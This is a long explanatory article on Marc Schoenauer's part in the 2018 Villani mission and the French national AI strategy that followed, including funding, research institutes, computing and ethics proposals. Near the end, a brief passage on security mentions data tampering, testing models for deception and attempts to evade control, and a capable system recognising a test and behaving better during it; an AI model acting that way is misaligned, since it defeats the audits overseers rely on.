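# Marc Schoenauer and the 2018 Villani mission on French AI strategy

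## How the Villani mission worked and what Schoenauer did in it

The Villani mission was a task force on artificial intelligence (AI) that worked for the French government from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe put Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, in charge of it. Its report, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018), informed the national AI strategy that President Emmanuel Macron announced on 29 March 2018. Marc Schoenauer, a researcher at Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology, was one of six members working under Villani.

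Schoenauer trained as a mathematician at the École normale supérieure in Paris. In 1980 he finished a thesis in numerical analysis and joined the CNRS, the national research organisation. In the early 1990s he turned to evolutionary computation, a family of methods that search for good solutions by repeated random variation and selection. He moved to Inria in 2001 and was president of AFIA, the French association for artificial intelligence, from 2002 to 2004.

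Villani won the Fields Medal in 2010, directed the Institut Henri Poincaré in Paris from 2009 to 2017 and then sat in the National Assembly for Macron's party. He was not an AI specialist. In the report's foreword, he admits that he deeply underestimated the field in the 1990s. He told OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses scientific and technological choices, that about ten years earlier he had warned a close collaborator who had gone into AI that not much was happening in it.

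### The commission and the team

Philippe launched the mission at the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers in Paris, where he was to hand Villani his letter of mission. Hôtel de Matignon (2017), the Prime Minister's office, announced the day before that France should have an ambitious AI strategy by the end of that year. The date soon slipped to January, as the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported in *Intelligence artificielle, une stratégie nationale pour janvier, la santé au menu*. Villani later said that the mission had taken six months instead of four because the subject was complex, and that the extra time had let his team prepare the material quite closely with the government before Macron presented the strategy in March 2018.

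The letter set two broad aims, which Villani summarised for OPECST halfway through the mission: to make France and Europe as competitive as possible in AI, and to ensure that the gains reach the whole of society instead of deepening inequality. *Les experts de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), a press note from Institut DATAIA, a research institute led by Inria's Saclay centre, gives a more practical version of the brief: find the best foreign uses of AI in public policy, pick the applications that the French state should deploy first, and open a national discussion on work and ethics.

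Much of the groundwork already existed. Under the previous president, François Hollande, 17 working groups had produced some sixty proposals between January and March 2017, in an exercise called France IA. Villani thought this mapping was excellent but somewhat rushed. OPECST had published its own report in March 2017, by the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot. The data protection authority, CNIL, had worked on the ethics of algorithms, and the employment advisory council had worked on jobs. Villani wanted his team to update these diagnoses and, above all, to say how to get from the present situation to the one they wanted.

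Four of the six members came from the French Digital Council, which advises the government on digital policy: its general secretary Yann Bonnet, the lawyer Charly Berthet, Anne-Charlotte Cornut, and François Levin, who had studied philosophy. Bertrand Rondepierre was an engineer at the defence procurement agency. Schoenauer was the only career researcher. In the foreword, Villani describes a "dream team" of seven, all working full time. The seventh may be Stella Biabiany-Rosier, an executive assistant at the Council, whose biography appears with the others at the end of the French edition. Ten people, including Biabiany-Rosier, are credited with assisting the mission.

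### Hearings, consultation and delivery

The team worked mainly by holding hearings. Early plans were for about 200. By 7 December 2017, when Villani gave OPECST his interim account, some 600 people were in contact with the mission and it had heard about 250 of them, mostly at round tables with an organised debate, according to the minutes in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017). It eventually heard 450 people, in France and abroad, according to Cassard's (2019) *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*, an account of the closing event for the Collège de France.

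The mission heard from a very wide range of people, whom Villani (2018) lists in the French edition. They included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International, the employers' federation MEDEF, the trade union CGT, several gendarmes and the Chief Rabbi of France. The team also visited people at their workplaces in Palo Alto, Beijing, Berlin, Regensburg, London, Zürich, Bologna, Lisbon, Tel Aviv and Haifa. Two science-fiction writers contributed short stories to the report.

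An online consultation opened shortly before the December session, on a platform that the non-profit Parlement & Citoyens had built in a hurry. Villani told OPECST that the consultation could matter a great deal even if only one contribution in ten brought a useful question or proposal, and that it would in any case make people more aware of the choices under discussion. He writes in the foreword that "thousands" of members of the public contributed ideas, while Cassard gives a figure of 1,600 participants.

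At the December session, he also worried that public opinion in France, and in Europe more generally, leaned towards anxiety about AI. He thought the technology was moving so quickly that the state had to act soon, but without binding itself too tightly. He declined to define AI, calling it a very mixed set of techniques that let software give answers so fine that they would seem to need human intelligence. His team ran workshops for deputies and senators so that parliament would know the subject before any bill arrived.

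The mission formally ended on 8 March 2018. Villani presented the report on 29 March at a day-long conference at the Collège de France. Macron closed the conference by announcing the strategy and more than €1.5 billion for it. A week later, Villani took the report back to OPECST, this time in a joint session with the Assembly's economic affairs committee.

### What the documents show about Schoenauer's role

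Schoenauer is listed first among the six names on the title page, with his rank at Inria but no title such as deputy or rapporteur. In his *Curriculum Vitae* (2020), he wrote that he had "seconded" Villani in the writing of the report from October 2017 to March 2018, which means he started some weeks after the launch. A later profile by the Swedish research network ELLIIT, *Marc Schoenauer*, uses the same verb. It probably comes from the French *seconder*, to assist, though an English reader may take it to mean that he was second in command. Schoenauer also used it in the same CV for his help with a report on European media. A week after the Villani report was delivered, Institut DATAIA described his role as *appui*, or support.

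His fullest account of the mission is in an interview with Inria's alumni association, *Marc Schoenauer: "Luck is a state of mind"* (Inria Alumni, 2026). In it, he says that he was part of the team Villani led and that Villani co-opted him. How Villani came to choose him is unclear. The foreword thanks Yann Ollivier, a former research associate of Villani's, for help with the first guidelines. Ollivier had also worked in Schoenauer's team, but neither man connects the two facts.

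Schoenauer was a named member of a small team and helped with the writing, but these documents don't show which parts of the text were his. None of them credits him with a particular chapter or proposal, and the biographies at the back of the French edition describe the members' careers but not who wrote what.

### His memories of the ministries

When asked in the same interview what he remembered most, Schoenauer first mentioned Villani's prodigious memory, gift for synthesis and humanity, then the team's mix of disciplines and its politics. He recounted with a smile, as an anecdote, that the team was "undoubtedly left-leaning", while Villani was a Macronist deputy at the time. Villani later joined the Greens and then left politics.

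He was struck by how differently the official institutions reacted to AI. The people around the Secretary of State for Ecology were close-knit and almost militant, determined to get as much as they could out of AI for their cause. The gendarmerie, the military force that polices much of France, came perfectly prepared and had already thought about how people might misuse AI and how to prevent it. He found the same range of attitudes among the trade unions but would not name any.

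He is harshest about the Ministry of Economics and Finance, which he accuses of "shameless cynicism". He says it cared only about the risk of social unrest and would let lorry driving disappear as an occupation if this happened gradually enough to avoid large protests. He was speaking eight years later, and his account doesn't include the ministry's side. He adds that the team met only one member of the minister's private office, but the list of people heard includes at least seven officials from the ministry's enterprise and treasury directorates, so the team had wider contact with the ministry. The charge may well be fair to what that adviser said, but it is weak evidence about the whole ministry. The interview also misdates the report to March 2019 instead of March 2018, a small reason to treat its details with care.

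Schoenauer says the team found it hard to foresee the side effects and misuses of the measures it recommended, though some of them look obvious in hindsight. He gives the example of allowing public researchers to work part-time for a private technology company, which turned out to carry "untenable constraints".

### What "meaningful" meant

The French title, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, is a pun that is mostly lost in English. It can mean to give AI a direction, to give it a meaning, or to make sense of it for other people, and Villani intended all three. Giving AI a direction meant an industrial policy with chosen sectors, more resources for public research and an economy that puts ecology first. As for meaning, Villani argued that AI is not an end in itself, and that it should reduce inequality and complement human work without alienating the worker. Making sense of AI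 meant explaining the technology to the public and funding research on why AI systems produce the results they do.

The report has six parts, on economic policy and data, research, jobs, ecology, ethics, and inclusion and diversity. Villani told OPECST that experimentation, sharing and sovereignty were the key words in all six. The French edition adds five annexes on education, health, agriculture, transport, and defence and security. These differ from the report's priority sectors, which include the environment, covered in its own part, but not education or agriculture. At least one early reviewer mistook the annexes for the priority sectors.

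### Data, sectors and the "European Google"

The economic part is the longest, and it begins with dependence on foreign technology. Villani and his colleagues borrowed a term from a 2013 Senate report, writing that France and Europe could already pass for "cybercolonies" in many respects. They pointed to a deal between Microsoft and the education ministry, and to the domestic intelligence service's use of software from Palantir, an American company with links to the CIA. They believed that market forces alone would not restore independence.

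They also thought France and Europe had to design their own model rather than copy the leaders. The United States, China, Britain, Canada and Israel had all developed AI in very different ways, so a "European Google" was not necessarily how France and Europe would succeed. Villani told OPECST that the gap between American and European investment in hardware was tens of billions of dollars, and that only China had produced real rivals to the American giants.

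The model they proposed was based on data. Most AI applications need data, but a handful of very large companies get most of the benefit, and wider circulation would shift some power back to public authorities, smaller firms and public research. They therefore proposed making data a common good, meaning a resource whose use and governance a community defines, rather than state property or data that anyone may download. The state would encourage companies to pool data and act as the trusted third party between them. In some cases it could force a company to open data of public interest. Citizens could use their new European right to retrieve their personal data and pass it to the state or a local authority to use in building public services. Europe would take a firm position on transfers of data outside the Union.

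During the April session, a member of the public put it to Villani online that sharing data conflicts with protecting privacy. According to the minutes in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018), Villani replied that protection comes first because it makes sharing possible, as a safety net makes acrobatics possible. He said that one person's medical file is worth very little by itself, that the value comes from comparing many, and that people who do not trust the system will stop contributing.

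Villani and his team wanted to concentrate the effort on four sectors: health, the environment, transport, and defence and security. Each serves a public interest, needs a push from the state and can keep public and private players interested over time. The team also looked for sectors in which France or Europe might have an advantage. In health, France tends to build large, centralised databases, though Villani complained that they were not linked to one another. In transport, Europe has a strong industry, but American or Asian driverless cars could still suddenly appear on its roads. Villani argued that without a push from the state, organisations in these sectors would continue to keep their data to themselves.

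The mission proposed much the same measures for each sector. The state would set concrete challenges, such as detecting disease early or providing urban transport without emissions. A shared platform would give researchers, companies and public bodies secure access to data, software and computing power, on terms that varied by user. "Innovation sandboxes" would temporarily relax some rules, help participants comply with the rest and fund tests in real conditions. The team also wanted more of France's public purchasing, close to €70 billion a year, to go to innovative European suppliers.

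The technology writer Olivier Ezratty criticized this reasoning soon after publication, in Opinions Libres' *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*. He admired the team and the introduction, but thought the report's faith in data was almost a reflex. He argued that data makes a company strong only when combined with products that sell worldwide, and that the more open data is, the less of an advantage it gives anyone. He counted 135 proposals, 113 of them about the use and market of AI within France, which he thought was a poor base for world leadership.

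The platforms with differentiated access address part of this problem, since a commons can exclude outsiders. But while pooled French hospital or traffic data could help a small company build a good service for France, the company would still have to find customers elsewhere. Villani's team explained how to spread the benefits of data more clearly than how a European company would use it to grow large.

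## The report's plan for research, talent and computing, and its results

Villani and his colleagues thought France had the scientists it needed to compete in AI but was losing them. French mathematics and computer science had a high reputation abroad. In the 1980s, Japan's economy ministry had chosen Prolog, a French programming language, for its Fifth Generation computer project. Several leading figures in deep learning, the neural-network method behind much of AI's recent progress, were also French. But researchers had long been leaving for foreign universities, and by 2018 they were also leaving for large technology companies. Villani welcomed the laboratories that Facebook and Google were opening or expanding in Paris as proof of France's appeal, but he feared they would hire too many researchers away from public laboratories. Those researchers also teach, and master's courses were already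 turning good students away because their lecture theatres were full.

Public researchers had good reasons to leave. A beginner with eight years of higher education earned about 1.7 times the minimum wage. Freedom was supposed to make up for the low pay, but researchers spent more and more of their time applying for grants, and only about 12% of applications to the national research agency succeeded in 2016 and 2017. Expertise was also scattered across universities, engineering schools and national bodies such as the CNRS, Inria and the CEA, the atomic energy commission. Villani's team suspected that this explained why French research was weakest in work across disciplines and between laboratories and companies. Entrepreneurs often took their ideas to the United States, where they found more money and quicker decisions.

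### How much money, and how much of it was new

Macron promised €1.5 billion over five years for the strategy. The best evidence on the results is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, France's national auditors. They found that the money came mostly from existing sources. Ministries moved funds within their budgets, and the government drew on investment programmes and innovation funds it had already set up, which allowed it to make announcements and start quickly. The auditors put no figure on the part that was new, but their findings show that the parliamentary science office is too generous when it describes the €1.5 billion, in minutes from the Assemblée nationale, as additional to what France already spent on research.

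They also found that nobody had kept rigorous accounts and that officials had great difficulty reconstructing them. Their best estimates for 2018 to 2022 follow.

| Part of the strategy | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 0 |
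| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

Research received about a third more than planned, while the economic part received less than a third of its planned budget. In the first phase, the government spent about five times as much on research as on the economy, although Ezratty had thought the report too concerned with the French market for AI.

### The interdisciplinary institutes

The team's main proposal was a network of four to six Interdisciplinary Institutes for Artificial Intelligence (3IA). They cited the example of Canada, a country of 36 million people that they counted among the four world leaders in AI. The Canadian government had set aside CAD 125 million (about €80 million) in its 2017–2018 budget to support research and to attract and keep talent. Montreal and Toronto were each to receive CAD 40 million of this, and Edmonton CAD 25 million. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research managed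 the fund and received another CAD 35 million over five years.

The French institutes would be "free zones" with large salary top-ups and far less paperwork. Researchers would use a purchasing card, and administrators would check purchases afterwards instead of authorising each one. Agreements with companies would take about a week. Foreign researchers would get help with residence permits, housing, schools and finding work for their partners. Companies would pay an annual fee for regular access to researchers and students, as they did at the Technion, a university in Haifa. An international jury would choose the institutes, and the state would fund them for at least seven years so that researchers would not have to keep applying for short grants.

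Villani and his colleagues wanted a single body to coordinate the network. They suggested a research institute whose mission was to use scientific excellence to serve technology transfer and society. They didn't name the institute, but the description fits Inria, Schoenauer's employer. Nothing shows that he wrote the passage. In June 2019, the government chose Inria to coordinate the research part of the strategy.

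By then the jury had made its choice. In April 2019 it selected four institutes, which together had 150 chairs, meaning funded positions for researchers:

- PR[AI]RIE in Paris, with 48
- 3IA Côte d'Azur, with 47
- MIAI in Grenoble, with 31
- ANITI in Toulouse, with 24

The state funded another 43 chairs elsewhere in 2020, as well as about 300 doctoral contracts.

Inria estimates that in four years the institutes and their partners, mostly companies, brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and trained more than 13,000 people a year. Inria coordinated the programme, so it is not a neutral source, and these figures measure activity more than scientific results. But the auditors at the Cour des comptes also consider the institutes a success. They think the strategy began to organise a field that France had not previously treated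 as a separate discipline, and that the priority given to research kept the country from falling behind.

The institutes started slowly, though, signing their agreements only in the summer of 2020 and beginning work in earnest in 2021, by which time some of their research plans risked becoming obsolete. They had four years of funding rather than seven or more. As that money ran down, the deputy Pradal, in *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*, asked the research minister about the future of the Riviera institute. The institutes also proposed six start-ups, but only three were founded, which was few for a scheme that Villani's team had hoped would help produce a new generation of companies.

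The auditors also think the selection jury paid too much attention to the projects on paper and too little to the long-term strength of the institutions behind them, and that this may be why it passed over Université Paris-Saclay. This was odd, because Villani had singled out DATAIA, the institute at Paris-Saclay, as already meeting nearly all the conditions for a 3IA institute.

Only 8% of the chairs in the four institutes were international, and the auditors found that efforts to recruit from abroad fell short of what the government had hoped. Some of those involved blamed low salaries and a lack of help with settling in. The "free zones" were supposed to solve both problems, so this part of the plan was probably never fully carried out.

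### From institutes to AI clusters

In November 2021 the government announced a successor scheme, the "IA Clusters", as part of the strategy's second phase. An international jury again advised on the choice. Nine clusters won funding: the four 3IA institutes, three Paris-area groups that had developed without the 3IA label, and two newcomers, one in Rennes and one covering Lorraine and Strasbourg. PR[AI]RIE received the most, €75 million, while DATAIA, selected this time, received €20 million.

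Budget cuts reduced the clusters' total funding from €450 million to €360 million and their contracts from seven years to five. The state committed the first money only in November 2024, three years after the announcement, and had paid out €61 million by the end of June 2025. It gave the 3IA institutes bridging funds in the meantime. Companies were keener than expected, and most clusters attracted far more than the required 20% in private co-funding, though Toulouse only just met the requirement. The Cour des comptes considers the clusters an improvement, partly because they bring all the centres under one label and include teaching from the start.

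### Computing

A few research projects needed a supercomputer with thousands of GPUs, the processors used to train AI models. Most needed only a few dozen, but quickly and with the freedom to try different set-ups. Villani's team therefore proposed both a supercomputer reserved for French researchers and their industrial partners, and a package giving research teams access to a private cloud, preferably run by a European company. They wanted the supercomputer to be free because they thought paying users would end up imposing conditions on everyone else. They acknowledged that a working group of Allistène, an alliance of French digital research bodies, had already proposed something similar.

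The supercomputer, Jean Zay, opened at Paris-Saclay in 2019. It initially ran at 16 petaflop/s, or 16 million billion calculations per second. This was well below the 200 petaflop/s of Summit in the United States, and below machines in Switzerland and Italy. Extensions brought it to 37 petaflop/s by June 2022, and another €45 million later raised it to 126. It has been open to companies and public administrations as well as researchers, and is free for most open research. A team of engineers helps users, an arrangement that partly inspired the European Union's "AI Factories".

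Jean Zay is probably the clearest success among the research proposals. Its main problem is that requests have exceeded capacity after every extension. In 2025 the Cour des comptes estimated demand at more than five times what was available. A much larger machine, Alice Recoque, was planned for the end of 2026 with European co-funding. The auditors doubt that the state can keep paying for most of this infrastructure, and expect public researchers to depend increasingly on access to private machines. That makes the cloud package look more important than it did in 2018, but the auditors do not list it among the main measures of either phase.

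### Pay

The team didn't think public laboratories could match the salaries of the large technology companies. They wanted to narrow the gap enough that young researchers who preferred public service could afford to choose it, which they said meant at least doubling starting pay. Doubling it from 1.7 times the minimum wage would have brought it to about 3.4 times.

The strategy's main measures do not include such a general rise. The state relied instead on chairs, which Villani described as giving a researcher a salary supplement and a small team for a limited time. Chairs can keep a few prominent people in France, but they do little for the much larger number of beginners the team was worried about. Seven years later, the auditors still described private-sector pay as a serious obstacle to recruiting academics.

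The auditors were also concerned about job security. Villani's team had called permanent posts one of the last advantages French research had over its competitors, but the AI clusters mainly pay for temporary contracts and hourly teaching. The auditors doubt that universities can build lasting courses this way. A €40 million scheme called AI Faculty France was meant to fund chairs only where a university created permanent posts. The government announced it in May 2024, had committed none of the money by June 2025 and then moved the scheme to the strategy's third phase.

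### Training

The boldest target was to triple the number of people trained in AI within three years, at every level from two-year courses to doctorates. The team wanted more AI in existing degrees and new joint degrees, such as law and AI. The government planned €128 million for higher education below the doctorate but committed none of it. The 3IA institutes did some teaching, but it was not their priority. The state also cancelled a planned €77 million research programme on digital technology and education after more than two years of preparation.

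Training got more attention in the second phase. The nine clusters trained 39,200 people in 2023 and aim to train 101,600 a year by 2030. That would multiply the number by about 2.6 in seven years, a much slower rise than Villani's goal. Because the figures begin in 2023, they don't show whether the number tripled between 2018 and 2021, but it seems unlikely that the strategy could have achieved this without a dedicated budget.

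The Cour des comptes is more worried about AI training for non-specialists. Specialist courses have grown, but schools, continuing education and most other degrees have adapted slowly. In its 2023 review of the strategy's research part, the court recommended that the ministry work out how many teachers and researchers trained in the use of AI the country would need, but two years later the ministry had not done so.

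### Moving between public research and companies

Villani's team wanted to let public researchers spend up to half their time working for a company, with extra pay at private-sector rates. Professors who went part-time would have to find someone to teach their classes, perhaps a postdoctoral researcher from their own group. The university could not refuse if the money and the teaching were assured. Time in industry would no longer harm a career. Researchers who founded companies would get leave and perhaps two or three years of financial support.

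Schoenauer later told Inria Alumni that the measure on part-time work for companies carried "untenable constraints". He did not say what they were, but the report contains some clues. Someone has to do the teaching, and the employers have to agree on who owns the results. Villani's team wrote that even the best joint projects ran into problems over intellectual property, which a person with two employers would face regularly. The team listed several ways of sharing it but did not choose one.

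Joint research between organisations did better. From 2018 to 2022, two networks of applied research institutes spent about €160 million on research to help companies innovate, four times the original forecast. It may be easier for a laboratory and a company to share a project than an employee. In 2025, the auditors still recommended that the state encourage movement between public research and the private sector.

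### Results outside research

The economic proposals described in the previous section did less well. The closest equivalent to the shared data platforms Villani wanted is the Health Data Hub, which the state founded in 2019 to bring together the health data of everyone treated in France. The hub stored the data on an American company's cloud, the kind of dependence on foreign technology that Villani had warned about. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found that it could not entirely rule out that American intelligence services would request access. The government promised to move to a European provider within two years but did not.

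The auditors say the platform ran very slowly as a result, and researchers could wait more than six months for permission to use data. In July 2025 the government announced a tender for hosting free of foreign control, with the service due in summer 2026. Ezratty had argued that open data alone would not make French companies strong. The Health Data Hub hardly tested his argument, because so little of the data became easy to use.

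The government also ran about a dozen "AI challenges" for ten companies and seven public bodies in Villani's four priority sectors. According to an evaluation by the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, the sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten, because nobody had rigorously tested whether it was robust enough to use.

### The later phases, and what the report can be credited with

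The strategy's second phase ran mainly from 2023 to 2025 and was supposed to spread AI through the economy. The government first promised €1.5 billion of state money and then planned €1.06 billion, of which it had committed €830 million and paid €289 million by June 2025. About two-thirds of the plan went to research and higher education. Only €10 million, or 1%, went to helping companies adopt AI. This money funded IA Booster, which gave about 700 small and medium-sized firms a paid assessment of what AI could do for them.

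The government had not anticipated the rise of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Even PEPR IA, the €73 million fundamental research programme designed from late 2021, did not make it a priority. Publicly funded French research had produced Bloom, a language model the auditors compare to GPT-3, but nobody brought together the companies and money to turn it into a product like ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's success, the state moved funds into generative AI, and about ten French companies soon emerged in the field. By 2025 France had more than 1,000 AI start-ups, twice as many as in 2021.

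The laboratories, chairs and computing power that followed the Villani report probably helped bring this about, since companies need trained people and machines. But the report can't take all the credit, because the turn to generative AI was a later decision and private investors supplied much of the money. International rankings are also little help in judging the report's effect. France rose from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025, too suddenly for institutes chosen in 2019 to explain the rise.

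A third phase began in February 2025 with more computing, training, trustworthy AI and, again, wider use of AI by companies. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government press kit from the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle, puts the government's investment since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion. The auditors' figures for the first two phases add up to about €2.1 billion committed, much of it not yet paid. The totals may differ partly because the two sides count different amounts of general research and innovation funding as AI. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, the deputy Valentin has since confronted the minister for AI with the contrast between the government's announcements and the auditors' findings.

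In later minutes from the Assemblée nationale, the parliamentary science office credits Villani, its former president, with first formulating the national strategy. That seems fair for research, where the institutes and the supercomputer closely follow his proposals. The Cour des comptes reviewed the report's recommendations with the help of the national AI coordinator and judged that about a third remained largely unimplemented in 2025. The coordinator runs the strategy and so has an interest in a favorable assessment. When a government adopts a measure four or five years after a report proposed it, the report may also not be the reason.

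## The report's proposals on ethics, work, inclusion and ecology

Four of the report's six parts are about ethics, jobs, inclusion and ecology. The accounts for the strategy's first phase have no separate budget line for any of the four, so their results are harder to trace than those of the institutes and the supercomputer. Some of the ideas reappeared in later French and European measures, though not necessarily because of the report.

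### A refused loan and the black box

Villani and his colleagues thought that society could not accept unexplained decisions about credit, jobs, housing, justice or health. Decisions made with neural networks are hard to explain, which is known as the black box problem. If a programmer writes a bank's lending rules by hand, the bank can easily explain why it refused a loan, for example because the applicant earns less than the minimum. A neural network instead learns from past loans by adjusting hundreds of thousands or even millions of numbers, called parameters, and its decision depends on a great many of them at once. The bank can see the application and the refusal, but it can't easily say what led from one to the other.

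Publishing the program's code would not help the applicant much, because the code mainly describes how to multiply and add the parameters, while what the network has learned lies in their values. An expert who also had the values could repeat the calculation but still might not find a reason in it. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) make a similar point for the CNIL, the data protection authority, in *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning*. They write that a network performs a very long series of simple operations, which doesn't correspond to any idea its developers had about the task. Hand-written rules can be opaque too. French administrations struggle to explain the rule-based programs that calculate benefits, because the code is decades old and each change in the law has added a layer to it.

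Villani's team wanted the state to fund three lines of research: models that are easier to explain, clearer user interfaces, and the psychology of what people accept as a satisfactory explanation. They took all three from a programme that DARPA, the American defence research agency, had launched in August 2016. The third line needs care because an explanation can satisfy people without being correct. For example, a bank's software might give income as the reason for refusing a loan when the network had relied mostly on the applicant's postcode.

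Berkouk and colleagues found more than 15,000 papers since 2016 that mention explainable AI, but no method with scientific consensus. In *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning* (2025), their overview of the same series, they add that the methods vary widely and that some are not robust. They suggest that the field cannot build shared foundations because AI developers and the public make such different demands of it. The team was right that explainability needed research, but nine years of research have not produced a method that banks can simply adopt.

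### Auditors and impact assessments

Because nobody could guarantee in advance how a learning system would behave, Villani's team also proposed a corps of certified public experts to examine such systems afterwards. The experts would work on court cases, on investigations by independent authorities and for the Defender of Rights, the official who handles discrimination complaints. They would be able to check documents and databases that companies otherwise protect as trade secrets. Their findings would carry weight in court, where outside observation of an algorithm is often not enough.

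The auditors could often test a system without its code. For a recruitment site, they could submit a very large number of invented CVs from men and women with the same careers, then compare the interviews and salaries offered to each group. The state could force the company to open an interface for such tests. The team also wanted journalists and associations to run audits, but doubted that any in France had the resources of ProPublica, an American newsroom with five full-time specialists.

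Besse, Garivier and colleagues (2018), in *Un bref aperçu du rapport Villani 2018*, a set of slides by researchers in Toulouse, asked whether the ethics part had ignored existing research on fairness in machine learning. This is a serious gap, because there are several ways to measure fairness and they can conflict. Take two groups of 100 loan applicants, and suppose that 50 people in group A and 20 in group B would fail to repay. A model produces these results:

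| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 50 | 20 |
| Refused who would have failed to repay | 40 | 16 |
| Refused who would have repaid | 10 | 4 |
| Share of bad borrowers caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of refusals that were right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of good borrowers wrongly refused | 20% | 5% |

The model treats the groups equally on two measures, but a good borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused. An auditor could pass or fail the model depending on the measure used, and Villani's team did not say who would choose the measure. Besse and colleagues also asked about the quality of the decisions themselves, which matters because a bank can fully explain a refusal that is wrong.

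The team's other safeguard was a discrimination impact assessment. Under the GDPR, the European data protection law, organisations must in some cases assess the risks to privacy before they process personal data, correct any problems and be able to prove to inspectors that they have done so. Villani and his colleagues wanted AI developers to do the same for discrimination, with free software to help the less experienced. The assessment would be cheap and come early enough to change the design. But companies would be assessing themselves, so the assessments would probably work only if the auditors, or someone like them, checked the results.

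The EU AI Act of 2024 similarly requires organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it for certain high-risk purposes, including credit scoring. For credit scoring, this puts the duty on the bank, whereas Villani's team had the developer in mind. As Berkouk and colleagues note, the Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might be able to provide that without explaining what happened inside the network. Villani's team pointed out that a French law of 1978 already let people learn and challenge the logic behind automated decisions.

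### Teaching, group rights and an ethics committee

Engineering schools and computing courses taught almost no ethics in 2018. Villani's team wanted students to learn to recognise ethical problems that the law does not settle, such as whether the programmer of a recommendation system should try to show people a wider range of views. The teaching would not consist of moral doctrine or a list of laws. Students of computer science or law could take the other as a second subject.

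Data protection law protects individuals, but the team saw a gap in it, because an algorithm can harm a whole group without using personal data about any member. For instance, police might use neighbourhood statistics to send more patrols to a poor area. The team called for collective rights over data but did not define them in detail. Its most concrete suggestion was to allow compensation in class actions over personal data, since at the time such actions could only stop an infringement. Parliament allowed this in June 2018, in a bill it was already considering when the report came out.

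The ethics committee was to be modelled on the CCNE, France's ethics committee for health and the life sciences, founded in 1983. It would advise the government on the government's own uses of AI and guide researchers and companies. Ministers, universities and the presidents of both parliamentary chambers could refer questions to it, and it could also choose its own. Members of the public would help set the agenda and debate the issues. France created a pilot committee for digital ethics under the CCNE in December 2019 and made it permanent in 2024. The state has probably followed this proposal more closely than the report's other ethics proposals.

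The Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable (2018) compared the Villani report with six other sets of recommendations and treated it as one of three official national policies. This is evidence that the report drew attention abroad, but not that it influenced the declaration's final content.

### Human control, policing and weapons

American police forces already used algorithms to predict where crimes would happen and who might commit them or become a victim, and French forces were considering doing the same. Villani's team urged caution and cited ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white ones. The software's maker replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. This is the same conflict as in the loan example.

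Villani and his colleagues also saw that leaving a human formally in charge might not be enough. A judge who frees a prisoner has to defend that choice only if the software advised against it, and a police officer has to defend a patrol route only if it differs from the recommended one. The team conceded that software doesn't tire, whereas some judges free fewer prisoners at the end of the day than in the morning. They wanted a procedure that always made it possible to hold a person responsible. They also asked whether there are decisions that machines should never make, but did not name any.

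The team stayed close to the French government's position on autonomous weapons. Humans should remain ultimately responsible for lethal force, and France, which had opened the United Nations discussion in 2013, should help write the rules. But France should not give up advanced capabilities pre-emptively or fall behind other states. The team proposed a scale of autonomy like the one for driverless cars. Torpedoes, anti-missile defences and remotely operated systems would not count as lethal autonomous weapons. The team thought the public mainly feared weapons that could adapt to any situation as a human can, which many experts considered distant and unlikely.

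This is a very high threshold. A weapon doesn't need human adaptability to find and attack people in a limited area. The team partly recognised this when they warned elsewhere in the chapter that anyone with a grounding in AI could connect a detection algorithm to a physical weapon. Because the components were civilian, ordinary arms controls might miss them. The team therefore proposed an observatory to monitor the spread of autonomous weapons, similar to the observatories for nuclear, biological and chemical arms.

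### Security and existential risk

Villani's team was concerned that attackers could manipulate an AI system's inputs, for example by altering a stop sign so that a driverless car misreads it. Attackers could also tamper with the system's training data or find new ways to exploit its weaknesses. The team wanted the national testing laboratory, LNE, to develop ways to measure AI's reliability, and the cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, to monitor the threats. The team also hoped that AI researchers would work with specialists in proving programs correct, a field in which France excels. In early 2025 the government brought LNE, ANSSI and Inria together in INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security. The Cour des comptes considers France's progress on trustworthy AI significant.

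The team set aside the idea that AI could threaten humanity, calling such concerns "speculative", and concentrated on the algorithms that already influenced people's news, purchases, jobs and credit. That was a defensible choice for a six-month mission in 2018, since the harms from these algorithms were well documented and the means to deal with them barely existed. The choice looks much less safe in 2026. Stuart Russell, one of the people the mission heard, had argued for years that a very capable machine with the wrong objective could be hard to correct. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. AI systems now carry out long tasks on their own, and their makers test the strongest ones for deception and attempts to evade control.

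The proposed audits would help only partly with this problem. Testing a recruitment site with invented CVs works well because the site can't tell them from real ones, but a more capable system may recognise a test and behave better during it.

### Was the ethics only words?

In *Enjeux éthiques situés de l'IA*, the philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy and the information scientist Manuel Zacklad cite the Villani report as an example of approaches to AI ethics that are "a little incantatory", meaning that they repeat the right words without changing much. Such approaches treat a technology as given and then try to soften its effects with legal limits and better explanations. Rouvroy and Zacklad prefer a "situated ethics", which involves questioning the assumptions behind the technology, such as the belief that data are objective. They argue that deep learning is opaque by nature and that no explanation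 can give its decisions a logic they never had. In their view, the people affected should help decide which systems to build, not merely answer surveys about the results.

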